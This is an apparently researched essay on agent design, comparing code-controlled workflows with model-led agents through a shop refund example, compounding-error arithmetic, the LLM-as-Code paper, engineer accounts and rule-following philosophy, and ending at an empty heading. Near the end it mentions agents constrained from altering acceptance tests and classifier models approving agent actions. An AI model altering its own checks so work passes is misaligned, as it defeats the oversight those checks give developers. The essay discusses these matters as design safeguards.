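# Can Control Be Separated from Intelligence in Capable AI Agents?

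## Workflows, agents and where decisions are made

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as answering a customer's complaint or fixing a software bug. The program's control flow determines which step runs first, what happens if a check fails, whether to try again and when the task is done. In an ordinary program, a developer writes the control flow in code beforehand. In an agent, the developer can instead let the language model choose the next step while the program runs. People who build agents disagree about which approach to use and how different the two are.

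### Language models, tool calls and the agent loop

A large language model is a machine learning model that continues text. In Simon Willison's example from *How coding agents work*, a model given "the cat sat on the" will almost certainly suggest "mat". The input text is called the prompt, and the output is called the response. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the software around it has to send the whole conversation again each time. The model also samples its response from a range of likely continuations, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Ordinary code is usually deterministic, meaning that it gives the same result every time for the same input and state.

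Text alone cannot send an email or look up an order, so the model needs a tool, which is a function that the surrounding software makes available. In Willison's example, the prompt includes instructions for requesting the weather by writing the name of a function and a city. When a user asks about San Francisco, the model writes a line naming the function and the city, which is known as a tool call. The software detects that line, runs the function, and adds the result (61 degrees, partly cloudy) to the conversation for the model to use in its answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model never runs anything on its own, but emits a structured request that code carries out.

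An agent loop repeats this exchange:

1. The software sends the model the task, the conversation so far and a list of tools.
2. The model responds with either a final answer or a request for one or more tools.
3. If the model requested a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The software sends the longer conversation back, and the cycle continues until the model responds without requesting a tool.

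*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, notes that the model could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. Developers therefore often set a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. The code and prompts around the model are called the scaffold, or harness, and a basic one takes only a few dozen lines.

Code executes every action in this loop, even when the model has chosen all of them. This is true of even the most autonomous agent on the market, so we learn very little about a system from the fact that "the code runs the tools". The important difference between systems is how far the code's next action depends on what the model wrote.

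### Workflows and agents

The usual definitions of "workflow" and "agent" come from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang (December 2024). It divides systems by their orchestration, meaning what determines which step, tool or model call runs when. A step is one unit of work, done by code, a model or a person. In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the control flow and calls a model at set points. In an autonomous agent, the model chooses each action in a loop and decides when to stop.

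Not everyone uses the words this way. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* applies "workflow" to any sequence of steps that meets a user's goal, so it describes agents as executing workflows. Definitions of "agent" have varied even more. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalls collecting 211 definitions from readers before settling on "tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's sense of both words is the one that fits the dispute about control.

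The boundary is soft even in that sense, as Schluntz and Zhang's own catalogue of workflows shows. Their simplest pattern is a chain, in which one model call might write marketing copy and the next translate it. Nothing the model writes changes which steps run. In routing, a classifier (often a model) sorts each input and sends it down one of several prepared paths. In orchestrator-workers, a central model breaks the task into subtasks that nobody defined beforehand and assigns them to other model calls. Anthropic classes all three as workflows, but orchestrator-workers fits the description "predefined code paths" only loosely, because the model decides how many subtasks there are and what each one is.

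Other writers do not draw a sharp line between workflows and agents. Hugging Face's *What are agents?* treats agency as a matter of degree and ranks systems by how much the model's output controls the program. At the lowest level, the output has no effect on program flow. At successive levels above that, it settles an if/else branch, picks a function and its inputs, and decides whether a loop continues. Near the top, it can start another agent. Microsoft's Agent Framework documentation describes a range from "model decides everything" to "code decides everything" and places most real applications in between, with developers choosing at each step whether a model, ordinary code or a person makes the decision. *Workflow vs. Agent* bases the distinction on who controls the next action while the system is running, rather than while it is being designed.

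The limited evidence on real systems suggests that many fall between fixed workflows and fully autonomous agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 working or pilot systems and surveyed the builders of 86 more. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, agents completed subtasks inside a structured workflow, and 68% of the surveyed systems ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in. These figures date from April to November 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the figures as fixed rates.

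*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public templates from n8n, a platform on which people build automations by connecting boxes on a screen. Only 23% of the templates ran in a straight line. The most common arrangement, at 27%, placed a model step between two logic steps. Some of those logic steps only reformat data, so the figure does not show that the model's output determines the branch in 27% of cases. It does show that a model is rarely an isolated final step whose output can only be displayed.

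### One refund request, three systems

Suppose an online shop receives this message: "The kettle leaks from the lid, and it came two days after my sister's birthday, so it's no use to me now. Can I have my money back?" The kettle cost £60. The shop refunds faulty goods according to how bad the fault is. It refunds the £5 delivery charge for a late parcel, and the price less £8 postage for unwanted goods. A member of staff must approve any refund above £50.

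In plain code, the customer picks a reason from a menu on a form (faulty, late or unwanted), and the shop never reads the message. The program looks up the order, applies a formula, and either pays or places the request in the staff queue. It cannot tell a bad leak from a slight one, so the formula for faulty goods has to be crude, and it returns the full £60. The program treats every request with the same reason, price and date the same way.

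In a workflow with model steps, a first model call might read the message and return one of four labels: faulty, late, unwanted or other. Code branches on the label, applying the fixed formulas to late and unwanted goods and sending "other" to staff. For faulty goods, a second model call returns the percentage of the price to refund. Code works out the sum and pays it, or sends it for approval if it is above £50. A last model call drafts a reply, which code sends before closing the case.

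The developer has fixed every branch here, but the customer gave three reasons, and the shop's rules don't specify which one takes priority. The refund would be £5 for "late", £52 for "unwanted" and up to £60 for "faulty". Choosing among them takes judgment, meaning a choice that the written rules leave to whoever carries out the step. The percentage is also a judgment, and it affects both the size of the refund and whether a person checks it. If the model puts the fault at 75%, the refund is £45 and is paid without anyone checking it. At 90%, the refund is £54, and a person checks it before it is paid.

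Built as an autonomous agent, the system consists of a model, the shop's policy in plain English and tools to look up an order, check a delivery date, write to the customer, issue a refund and pass the case to staff. On one run, the model might check the order, ask for a photograph of the lid and then issue a refund. On another, it might issue the refund immediately. The developer can still build the £50 limit into the refund tool, so that it rejects any larger payment without approval. But a limit on each payment would allow two payments of £30. The workflow avoids this problem because no path contains a second payment. With the agent, the developer has to anticipate it and make the tool add up what the customer has already received.

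| Decision | Plain code | Workflow with model steps | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | The customer, from the developer's menu | The model, from the developer's four labels | The model, which need not name a category at all |
| Amount | The developer's formulas | The developer's formulas for late and unwanted goods; the model's percentage for faulty ones | The model, within the limit in the refund tool |
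| Next step | The developer's code | The developer's code, branching on the model's label and percentage | The model |
| When to stop | The developer's code | The developer's code | The model, unless it reaches the maximum number of rounds |

The task of handling refunds doesn't determine whether a shop should use a workflow or an agent. Anthropic uses refund requests to illustrate routing, but the same post recommends agents for customer support and notes that code can issue the refund. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of a decision too nuanced for fixed rules and therefore suited to an agent. *Workflow vs. Agent* describes using a script for simple refunds and an agent for the others.

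### What clean separation would require

People who want code in charge often want to keep the model's unpredictability away from anything that matters. Here, a clean separation means that no choice by the model affects which consequential actions the system takes. Consequential actions are those with effects outside the system that are costly or hard to undo, such as paying a customer or deleting a record. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Analysis may vary from run to run so long as its effects stay isolated, but write operations, security-relevant actions and irreversible external effects need earlier or stronger control.

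Clean separation bundles together three claims, and a system can satisfy some of them without the others:

- Fixed paths: code fixes which paths exist. A reader can check this by listing the branches in the program, though it is less clear what the check is worth if a model wrote the program. The refund workflow passes. The agent does not, since it assembles its path as it goes.
- Independent routing: the model does not influence which path the system takes. To test this, keep the request and the code the same, swap in a different model output, and see whether another branch runs. The refund workflow fails as soon as "late" replaces "faulty".
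- Independent content: on any given path, the model does not influence what the consequential actions contain, such as the sum, the recipient or the wording. The refund workflow fails here too, because the model's percentage sets the payment.

Small changes to the workflow can make some of these claims true and others false. If the shop pays a flat sum for each label instead of a percentage, code determines the content of every payment, but the model still does the routing. If the shop instead brings back the customer's menu and the formulas, and the model writes only the reply, routing is independent of the model, but the model might promise the customer something the shop never agreed to. This system would rank at the very bottom of Hugging Face's scale, which measures influence on program flow and leaves out content. To satisfy all three claims, the shop could have the model summarise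 complaints for its monthly statistics and keep those summaries out of every refund decision. That would be a clean separation, but the model would contribute nothing to the refund.

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the model "cannot alter the program's execution path". It also allows the program to ask the model which stage should come next and to branch on the answer. These statements are consistent if the first means that the model cannot add a branch that the code lacks, but not if it means that the model has no influence on which branch runs.

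There are three main answers to the question of control. The first is that code should hold it, which Qi and colleagues defend for any task whose structure is known. The second is that a fixed control flow moves the model's choices into the steps rather than removing them. *Workflow as Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar effect, where values that the model supplies may influence later branches that code applies. The third is that capable models should direct themselves. *IACT* (2025), for example, supplies tools and general principles and leaves all decisions about how to do the task to the agent.

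How much the choice between a workflow and an agent matters depends on how much performance an agent loses when it is restricted to a fixed workflow, with the same model, tools and tasks. It also depends on the work. A refund has a short list of possible steps and a fairly clear right answer. For an open-ended task, such as finding out why a company's customers are leaving, nobody can list the steps in advance, and there is often no agreed measure of success.

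## The case for keeping control in code

Qi and colleagues, who published their LLM-as-Code design in June 2026, argue that code should control looping, branching and stopping. They describe three ways agents fail on long software tasks. An agent may lose an early finding when the conversation grows so long that the software has to cut it, report a bug as fixed before any test has run, or abandon a correct diagnosis because the latest test failed. Qi and colleagues trace all three failures to a single decision to let a model that samples its output run the loop, whereas developers usually treat them as separate faults and try better prompts, longer context windows or more retries.

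### Deterministic and probabilistic steps

Qi and colleagues divide the steps of a task into deterministic and probabilistic ones. A deterministic step, such as repeating an action eight times or taking a branch when a condition holds, is right only if it runs exactly as specified. A probabilistic step, such as summarising a text or judging whether an answer is good enough, leaves the right output open. Programming languages handle deterministic steps perfectly, however long the input is. Language models are useful for probabilistic steps because they can produce a sensible output for an input that nobody foresaw. But when a model decides what to do next, it samples that decision too, which Qi and colleagues call a category error.

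Qi and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches eight web pages, summarises each one and writes a report. A three-line loop can fetch the pages. A model in charge of the same job might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. They give no figures for how often such errors happen.

Control in code isn't perfect, because developers often write wrong branches. But a program with a wrong branch makes the same mistake on every run, so a test can find it and one correction removes it. If a model skips a step on one run in fifty, the error is harder to catch and fix.

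### Rules in a prompt

The argument also applies to rules. Qi and colleagues print part of an instruction file from one of their own agents, which explains how to add a feature to a Python codebase. Some of its rules cover naming, and others set the order of steps, such as running the linter (a program that checks code for common mistakes) before any commit and running the tests before sharing the code. A model given these rules in a prompt follows them only with some probability. If code runs the linter before every commit, that step no longer depends on the model.

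Common remedies don't solve this problem. Developers can force a model's output into a valid format, but the model can still skip a step. They can also ask the model to write a plan first and have code execute it, but the code will run the plan as written even if it is a bad one.

This is correct as a claim about guarantees, because no prompt can bring the risk to zero in a system that samples. Qi and colleagues also make the empirical claim that models forget more rules as the list grows and forget rules about order first. They support the claim about longer lists with studies from 2023 and 2024, which tested models several generations old, so the size of the problem in current models is an open question.

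### Context that depends on depth

An agent loop resends the whole conversation at every step, so if each step adds 1,000 words, the model reads about 50,000 words at step 50. Qi and colleagues note that this costs money and takes time, and that models reason less well over long inputs.

Qi and colleagues instead treat each model call as a function call in a program. A running call has the full context of the calls that led to it. When it finishes, the caller keeps only a summary of its result. In a code review, for instance, a parent function starts one reviewer for each changed file and receives one summary from each, so no reviewer reads another's work. Qi and colleagues conclude that context grows with the depth of the calls rather than the number of steps.

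That conclusion is slightly too strong. A parent that reviews 40 files ends up with 40 summaries, so its context still grows with each step it starts, only much more slowly. A summary can also leave out a detail that a later step needs, which is the problem Qi and colleagues find with shortened conversations. Much of the saving comes from splitting up the context, and a developer can do that without taking control away from the model, because an autonomous agent can also hand a subtask to another agent and get back a summary.

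### The arithmetic of compounding errors

The most persuasive part of the case is a short calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is p^n. With 99% accuracy and 100 steps, that is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If code takes over 90 of the steps and never fails, the model handles only ten, and the chance rises to 0.99^10, or about 0.90.

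This is a large gain, but it isn't peculiar to code. Two other changes produce almost exactly the same number:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that no error remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes all 100 steps at 99% accuracy | 0.99^100 | 0.37 |
| Code takes 90 steps and the model takes 10 | 0.99^10 | 0.90 |
| The model takes all 100 steps, and the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten | 0.999^100 | 0.90 |
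| A model with a tenth of the error rate takes all 100 steps | 0.999^100 | 0.90 |

Errors still compound over the steps left to the model. If a task has 1,000 steps and code handles 90% of them, the model still handles 100, and the chance of a flawless run is back to 0.37.

The calculation also assumes that every step is equally hard, which is unlikely, because the steps that code can take over are usually the easy ones. Suppose the model is 99.9% accurate on the 90 routine steps and 95% accurate on the ten that need judgment. It then completes the run without an error about 55% of the time. Moving all the routine steps into code raises that only to 60%. How much code control helps therefore depends on where the errors occur, which p^n doesn't capture.

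### Whether errors compound this way

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and states its two assumptions: accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and the model never corrects itself. To test how models behave, the researchers gave each one a dictionary that paired words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning, but the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

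Sinha and colleagues also edited the conversation history to include wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made. For models like these, p^n overestimates the chance of completing a long run, and a design that starts each call with a short, clean context has an advantage. But the effect disappeared in "thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. One of them, GPT-5, could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

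More recent evidence points in the opposite direction. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on business tasks that require calls to other software, giving them subtasks both singly and in chains of up to 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. Compounded over 20 subtasks, that predicts a pass rate of about 35%, but the actual rate was 72.7%. Across all the models, on the nine sets of tasks without suspected grading problems, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

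Some of this gap comes from the grading. Wan and colleagues checked only the final answer and the earlier steps that later ones depended on, so an agent could get a minor step wrong and still pass. But much real work also tolerates minor errors, and most users want a run that succeeds, even if it isn't flawless as the formula requires. Wan and colleagues also suggest that success is correlated within a run, since a model that handles the start of a chain tends to handle the rest.

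Other evidence comes from plots of agents' success rates against how long each task takes a person. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person, which is the continuous form of p^n. Ord has since withdrawn the idea and now thinks the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that these plots cannot establish a falling risk either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of tasks that each carry a constant risk can produce the same curve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law, and adds that the likely alternative is no more favorable, since runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

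### How often agents catch their own mistakes

The table's 0.90 for an agent that repairs its own errors depends on the agent repairing nine in ten of them, and little evidence supports so high a rate. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from only about 19% of its faulty steps on two tests of multi-turn tool use. At that rate, the chance that no error remains after 100 steps rises only from 0.37 to 0.44.

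In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a model annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. These figures can't give a general recovery rate, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent caught its mistake and succeeded. They do show that having the evidence in the conversation is often not enough for agents to correct an error.

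The same study gives mixed support for keeping control in code. Wang and colleagues recommend independent judges that read the unused evidence, and task requirements fixed at the start. Code can make such checks compulsory. But most faults began as wrong decisions or invented facts about the task, and a loop written in code does not stop a model from inventing facts.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that error correction can get a model through a very long task without mistakes when code controls the process. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. The system called a model separately for each move and sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins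 the vote with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). For a model that is right 99% of the time, a lead of four votes cuts the error rate to about one in 100 million per move, which gives roughly a 99% chance of completing the puzzle without an error. The system made no errors, using a relatively small model.

So compounding errors are no barrier when every step is small and voting can settle the answer. But Meyerson and colleagues assumed that someone had already divided the task into steps, and they acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle without a model. For most tasks people give to agents, finding the right steps is a large part of the work.

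### Whether a stronger model helps

Qi and colleagues argue that a stronger model "cannot guarantee" reliability, because it lowers the error rate per step without stopping errors from compounding. This holds for any accuracy below 100%. A stronger model can still help, though people sometimes take the argument to mean that it cannot.

It is also a weak claim. Sinha and colleagues derive a formula by which a model with 99% accuracy on each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error. With a tenth of the error rate, or 99.9% accuracy, the figure is 693 steps, about ten times as many. At 99.99%, a 100-step run is flawless 99% of the time, and a guarantee would improve on that by one percentage point. That point is 10,000 refunds a day for a company that handles a million, so the company might badly want the guarantee, but someone who uses an agent to tidy a spreadsheet probably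 wouldn't notice the difference.

The argument therefore supports writing a step in code when code can do it exactly and a rare failure would do serious damage. Qi and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that the failures of model-led agents "will not be resolved by scaling alone", but this follows only if "resolved" means "reduced to zero".

### Will Larson's experience

Will Larson, who built internal agents at the company Imprint, has described two cases in which a model could not follow a simple rule reliably enough. The first appears in *Building an internal agent*, from around New Year 2026. Engineers at Imprint posted proposed code changes in a chat channel for colleagues to review. Larson asked a model-led agent to read the last ten messages, look up each change and add a "merged" emoji to the finished ones. This mostly worked, but the agent sometimes marked a change that was still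 waiting for review, and then nobody reviewed that change.

Larson's team responded by adding a setting that lets a script, rather than the model, coordinate a workflow. The script has the same tools and can call a model where that helps.

*Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks*, a later post from 2026, describes how a stronger model affected an agent that Larson had built to read security alerts and notify the right teams about the critical ones. Upgrading from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 made the agent "quite good" at working out who owned a piece of code, which takes some investigation. But the agent still passed on alerts of high and even medium severity, despite repeated instructions in capital letters. Larson moved the filter into a script and kept one model call to find the owners and another to write the message. Larson writes that the new version "works 100% of the time".

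This is one engineer's account and gives no before-and-after error counts, but it closely fits the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic steps. An alert's severity is a labelled field in the incoming data, so a script can read it exactly. Ownership has no such field, and identifying the owner is the part that improved with the stronger model. The "100%" can hardly mean that the model always names the right owner, since the post describes its choice as the most likely team.

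Larson also moves control into code only after trying the model first. In the earlier post, every workflow at Imprint starts under the model's control, and the team rewrites in code those that prove too slow or unreliable. In the later one, Larson recommends using the model-led version as a prototype to learn what the steps are and which are hard. On this account, a recurring task moves to code control once people understand it.

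### The OSWorld result

Qi and colleagues support their argument with a test on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications. Their agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded 86.8% of the time with at most 15 steps. The same model without their framework scored 72.1% with up to 100 steps.

These two numbers do not cover the same tasks. An appendix to the paper explains that the agent targets three of the benchmark's groups of tasks. The 72.1% is the model's score on the whole benchmark, as Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, confirms. The appendix also gives scores for each group, which make a fairer comparison:

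| Group of tasks | Sonnet 4.6 alone, up to 100 steps | LLM-as-Code with Sonnet 4.6, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 78.5% | 93.5% |
| Several applications | 60.2% | 80.0% |
| Operating system | 91.7% | 100% |

The advantage remains, at between 8 and 20 percentage points, but it is less clear that code control produced it. The agent is part of OpenProgram, the software that Qi and colleagues released. Its code runs a cycle in which the agent observes the screen, plans, clicks and verifies the result. The agent also has an image-recognition model that detects objects on the screen and software that reads on-screen text. So it differs from the plain model in at least three ways: code runs the loop, the agent checks every action, and the model has help seeing the screen. Qi and colleagues did not test these differences separately. The natural comparison would be a model-led agent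 with the same aids, and without one the result shows only that the whole package works well.

The step counts may not be directly comparable either. One pass through observing, planning, clicking and verifying can involve several model calls, so 15 steps here may not amount to a seventh of the work.

Other systems on the leaderboard have made large gains without LLM-as-Code. Sonnet 4.6 reached 81.5% on the whole benchmark in a framework from the company Pointer, which also lets the model act by writing code. With no added framework, two stronger Anthropic models did well too. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%, each in a single run in August 2026. On this benchmark, using a better model has raised scores about as much as using a better framework.

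### What Qi and colleagues concede

Qi and colleagues take a more moderate position than their slogan suggests. They do not want a fixed pipeline, and they criticise tools that make developers draw every path in advance. Their programs can let the model choose the next stage, and some loops leave most decisions to the model. For a request such as "explore this code for security issues", code limits the number of steps and checks when to stop, while the model chooses each step. This is very close to an ordinary agent loop with a maximum number of rounds. OpenProgram also includes a general-purpose autonomous agent loop among its built-in functions.

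*Agent-Native by Design* (2026) builds a similar compromise into a programming language called Jac. The developer defines which steps are available, and the model selects among them while the program runs.

Qi and colleagues also accept that model-led control may suit fully exploratory work, such as brainstorming or research with no known stages. Their claim covers only workflows with a known structure, such as Larson's security-alert workflow. Even there, the model chooses which team should get each alert, and the script sends it.

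## How judgment returns inside the steps

Philosophers, lawyers and sociologists have long argued that written rules leave choices to whoever applies them, much as Larson's script leaves the choice of team to a model. One person writes a rule in advance, and someone else must later decide whether it covers a particular case. These arguments are about people, and only part of each applies to a computer program.

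### Why rules do not apply themselves

The philosophical version comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). The encyclopedia article *Wittgenstein* gives the example of a student who counts objects in pairs up to 1,000 and then starts taking two pairs at a time. The student may believe the instruction meant this all along. A teacher can add a second rule about how to apply the first, but the student can misread that rule too, and so on without end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* quotes the paradox Wittgenstein drew from such cases: "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because anything anyone does will fit some reading of the rule.

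Saul Kripke used arithmetic to restate the problem in 1982, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. His example is someone who has only ever added numbers below 57, and a function called quaddition, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Every sum this person has done fits both addition and quaddition, so their past answers can't show that they meant addition by "plus", or that 68 + 57 should come to 125 rather than 5. Kripke calls the suggestion that they meant quaddition "absolutely wild" but finds it very hard to name the fact that rules it out. One candidate he considers and rejects is that the person works like a machine whose operations embody addition.

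This difficulty mostly doesn't arise for software. A program that adds 68 and 57 will return 125 whatever its developer meant by "plus". We need to know what the developer meant to decide whether the program has a bug, but not to run it. Wittgenstein's argument therefore gives no reason to think that a condition such as "refund above £50" needs fresh judgment each time the program checks it.

Clarifying a prompt, by contrast, gives the model more text to interpret. If the shop's prompt asks for a refund in proportion to the fault and the model is too generous, the developer can add a sentence about what counts as a serious fault, but the model then has to work out how that sentence applies. Such clarifications often help, though they never make the step mechanical.

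The legal version is less sceptical and closer to what happens in a workflow. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones. Deduction can't settle a case in the penumbra, because the doubt is about whether the word applies. Hart wrote that "fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded", so someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word covers the case.

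Hart returned to the park in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, which calls this feature of rules their "open texture". Rules have it because their makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and don't decide what they want in an unforeseen case until it arrives. Whoever banned vehicles from the park chose quiet over cars, but never had to choose between quiet and a child's electric toy car because nobody thought of one. The message about the kettle is a similar case, because the shop never considered a customer with three reasons at once. Even a perfect reading of the message would not reveal which rule the shop prefers.

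Lawmakers can respond by freezing the meaning of a word, so that it covers the same things whatever the consequences. Hart says this settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". The plain-code version of the shop applies a frozen meaning in this way when it pays £60 for a barely noticeable leak. Lawmakers can instead set a loose standard, such as a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work, and leave a regulator or court to apply it. A workflow deliberately delegates judgment in the same way when it asks a model what percentage of the price a fault deserves.

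According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008), Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the 1958 debate, went further and insisted that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself. On Fuller's view, code differs from law because a program follows the wording of a condition even when the result defeats the rule's purpose.

*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* also describes when the problem would disappear. If the world had a finite number of features, and people knew every way these could combine, they could write rules that never called for another choice. This would be a world fit for "mechanical" jurisprudence. Hart thought our world plainly isn't like this, but the inside of a computer program often is. An order record has a fixed list of fields, the price is a number, and every number is either above 50 or not. There is likewise no penumbra of unclear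 cases when Larson's script reads the severity of an alert.

But some person or scanner had to assign that severity earlier. The judgment happens when a messy event becomes a value that code can read. The customer makes it in the plain-code shop, and the model makes it in the workflow. The legal argument applies to software at this step, and only weakly elsewhere.

### Officials and plans

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about teachers, police officers, social workers and other officials who deal directly with the public. According to its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, Lipsky argues that these workers have wide discretion and must interpret policy case by case, with heavy caseloads and unclear goals. The policy they carry out can therefore differ greatly from the written one.

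The point about discretion applies to the refund workflow. The shop's real policy is the combined result of its labels and percentages over thousands of requests, which the flowchart doesn't show. The point about caseloads applies less well, since a long queue doesn't make a model take shortcuts. A model is also more uniform than a group of officials like Lipsky's. Twenty clerks would each interpret "faulty" slightly differently, while a model that leans towards "late" does so with every customer. This makes a bad tendency more damaging but also easier to measure and correct. Discretion doesn't have to mean a loss of control in either setting, and Lipsky's book also shows how agencies regularly align front-line work with public purposes.

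In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 report from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Suchman criticised AI researchers for treating a plan as a model of the action that follows it. She compared a plan to a map. A map can leave out most detail because the traveller can also see the terrain, but it is useful only if the traveller works out how the two correspond. The report's abstract describes plans as "inherently vague" for this reason.

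The instructions inside a model step are a plan in this sense, because the model has to match them to the message it receives. The workflow's control flow is not, because code takes the specified branch whether or not it suits the circumstances. Suchman's comparison also points to a weakness of workflows, since a traveller can look up from the map but a model step receives only what the code passes to it. The model that rates the leaking kettle has the customer's description but no view of the lid. If the developer didn't foresee that a photograph might help, the workflow will have no step that requests one.

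### Labels and extracted values

In a workflow, the model's judgment can affect what happens in at least five ways. The model may supply a label that selects a branch, a value that later code reads, a summary that limits the information later steps receive, a conclusion that the work is finished, or the text of a message or program.

Judgment is easiest to spot when a model assigns labels. Tang and colleagues describe a template on the automation platform n8n that checks a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes. A model sorts each new message into a category such as "High Priority", "Inquiry" or "Finance/Billing", and each category leads to a different prompt. An urgent message gets a short draft reply with clarifying questions, while a billing message gets one that confirms amounts, due dates and invoice numbers. A message from a customer who threatens to leave over a wrong bill fits both categories,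 so the model's choice determines whether the draft addresses the threat to leave or the billing details. The template saves its replies as drafts, so a person can still notice a poor choice before sending one.

A label usually appears in the code right beside the branch it selects. An extracted value can affect a branch several steps later, and the connection is easy to miss. Tang and colleagues trace one such connection through a template that tracks invoices:

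1. A user uploads an invoice to the chat program Slack, and software converts the image to text.
2. A Claude model extracts fields from the text, such as the vendor, the total and the amount due.
3. Code strips out stray formatting, tidies the numbers and looks for duplicates.
4. Code compares the fields with existing records in a database and sets a value called "next_action".
5. A switch named "Decide Fate" reads that value and selects a branch.

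A copy of the public listing for ScraperNode's template *Automated invoice payment tracking with OCR, Claude AI, Slack & Notion DB* gives seven possible actions. They include creating an unpaid invoice, adding a partial payment, marking an invoice as paid in full and sending the case to a person.

Suppose the database holds an unpaid invoice for £1,250, and a receipt for £250 arrives. If the model extracts the right amount, the code records a partial payment. If the model returns £1,250, the code marks the invoice as paid in full. If it returns £12,500, the code detects an overpayment and asks for a manual review. The switch works correctly in all three cases, but its checks can catch a misread amount only when it conflicts with the database.

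Tang and colleagues make the same point in general terms. The template checks for malformed, inconsistent, duplicate or ambiguous output but doesn't fully compare the result with the original invoice. In ambiguous cases, it requests human approval through a Slack message that shows earlier payments, the current receipt and the new total. But if those amounts come from the same faulty extraction, a reviewer who doesn't open the file may well approve the mistake.

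In this template the model never calls a tool or explicitly chooses a branch, but it still strongly influences what the system records. Someone who looked only at the control flow would find nothing wrong, which is one reason security engineers analyse data flow separately.

### Summaries and completion checks

A summary can determine an outcome without any code branching on it. Suppose customers of the online shop often send long chains of emails, so the developer adds a step that summarizes each chain in three sentences before the labelling step reads it. If the summary of the kettle complaint mentions the late parcel and the missed birthday but leaves out the leak, the labelling step will probably output "late", and the customer will get £5. A test of the labelling step alone would pass, and the log would show a sensible label for the text it received.

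Any design that shortens what it passes to later steps, including LLM-as-Code, has this weakness. Information can also be lost before any model is involved. In the invoice template, the model receives text that other software extracted from an image, so a smudged digit may already be wrong by then.

When a model performs a loop's completion check, its judgment determines when the loop ends. For example, a developer might write code that repeats two model calls, one to draft an answer and one to review it, until the reviewing model approves.

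How well this works depends on the task. Suppose 70% of drafts are correct, and the reviewer approves 95% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones. If each attempt is independent, about 92% of the approved drafts will be correct. On a harder task, where only 10% of drafts are correct, the same loop and reviewer will approve mostly wrong drafts, about 65% of the total, with the same message that the work is finished.

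*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* therefore recommends fixing the exit conditions before a run and preventing the model from changing them. In its example, a coding agent has to add validation of international bank account numbers (IBANs) to a payment system. The change must meet seven conditions, all of which code can check. For instance, the system must reject invalid numbers with a particular error code, all existing tests must pass, and the agent must not add an unapproved software library or alter the acceptance tests. Agents can write quite different programs and still pass if they meet all seven conditions.

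Even these checks leave some decisions to the model. None of the conditions covers IBANs in lowercase letters, so one program might accept them and another might reject them, and both would pass. The agent has then made a decision about the company's payment system that nobody asked it to make. A developer who notices this gap can add an eighth condition, but the agent still decides any case that nobody has noticed.

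If a second model does the checking, the check becomes probabilistic too. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can use a classifier model to approve actions. The paper leaves open when such a check can reliably keep errors contained.

### The content of messages and code

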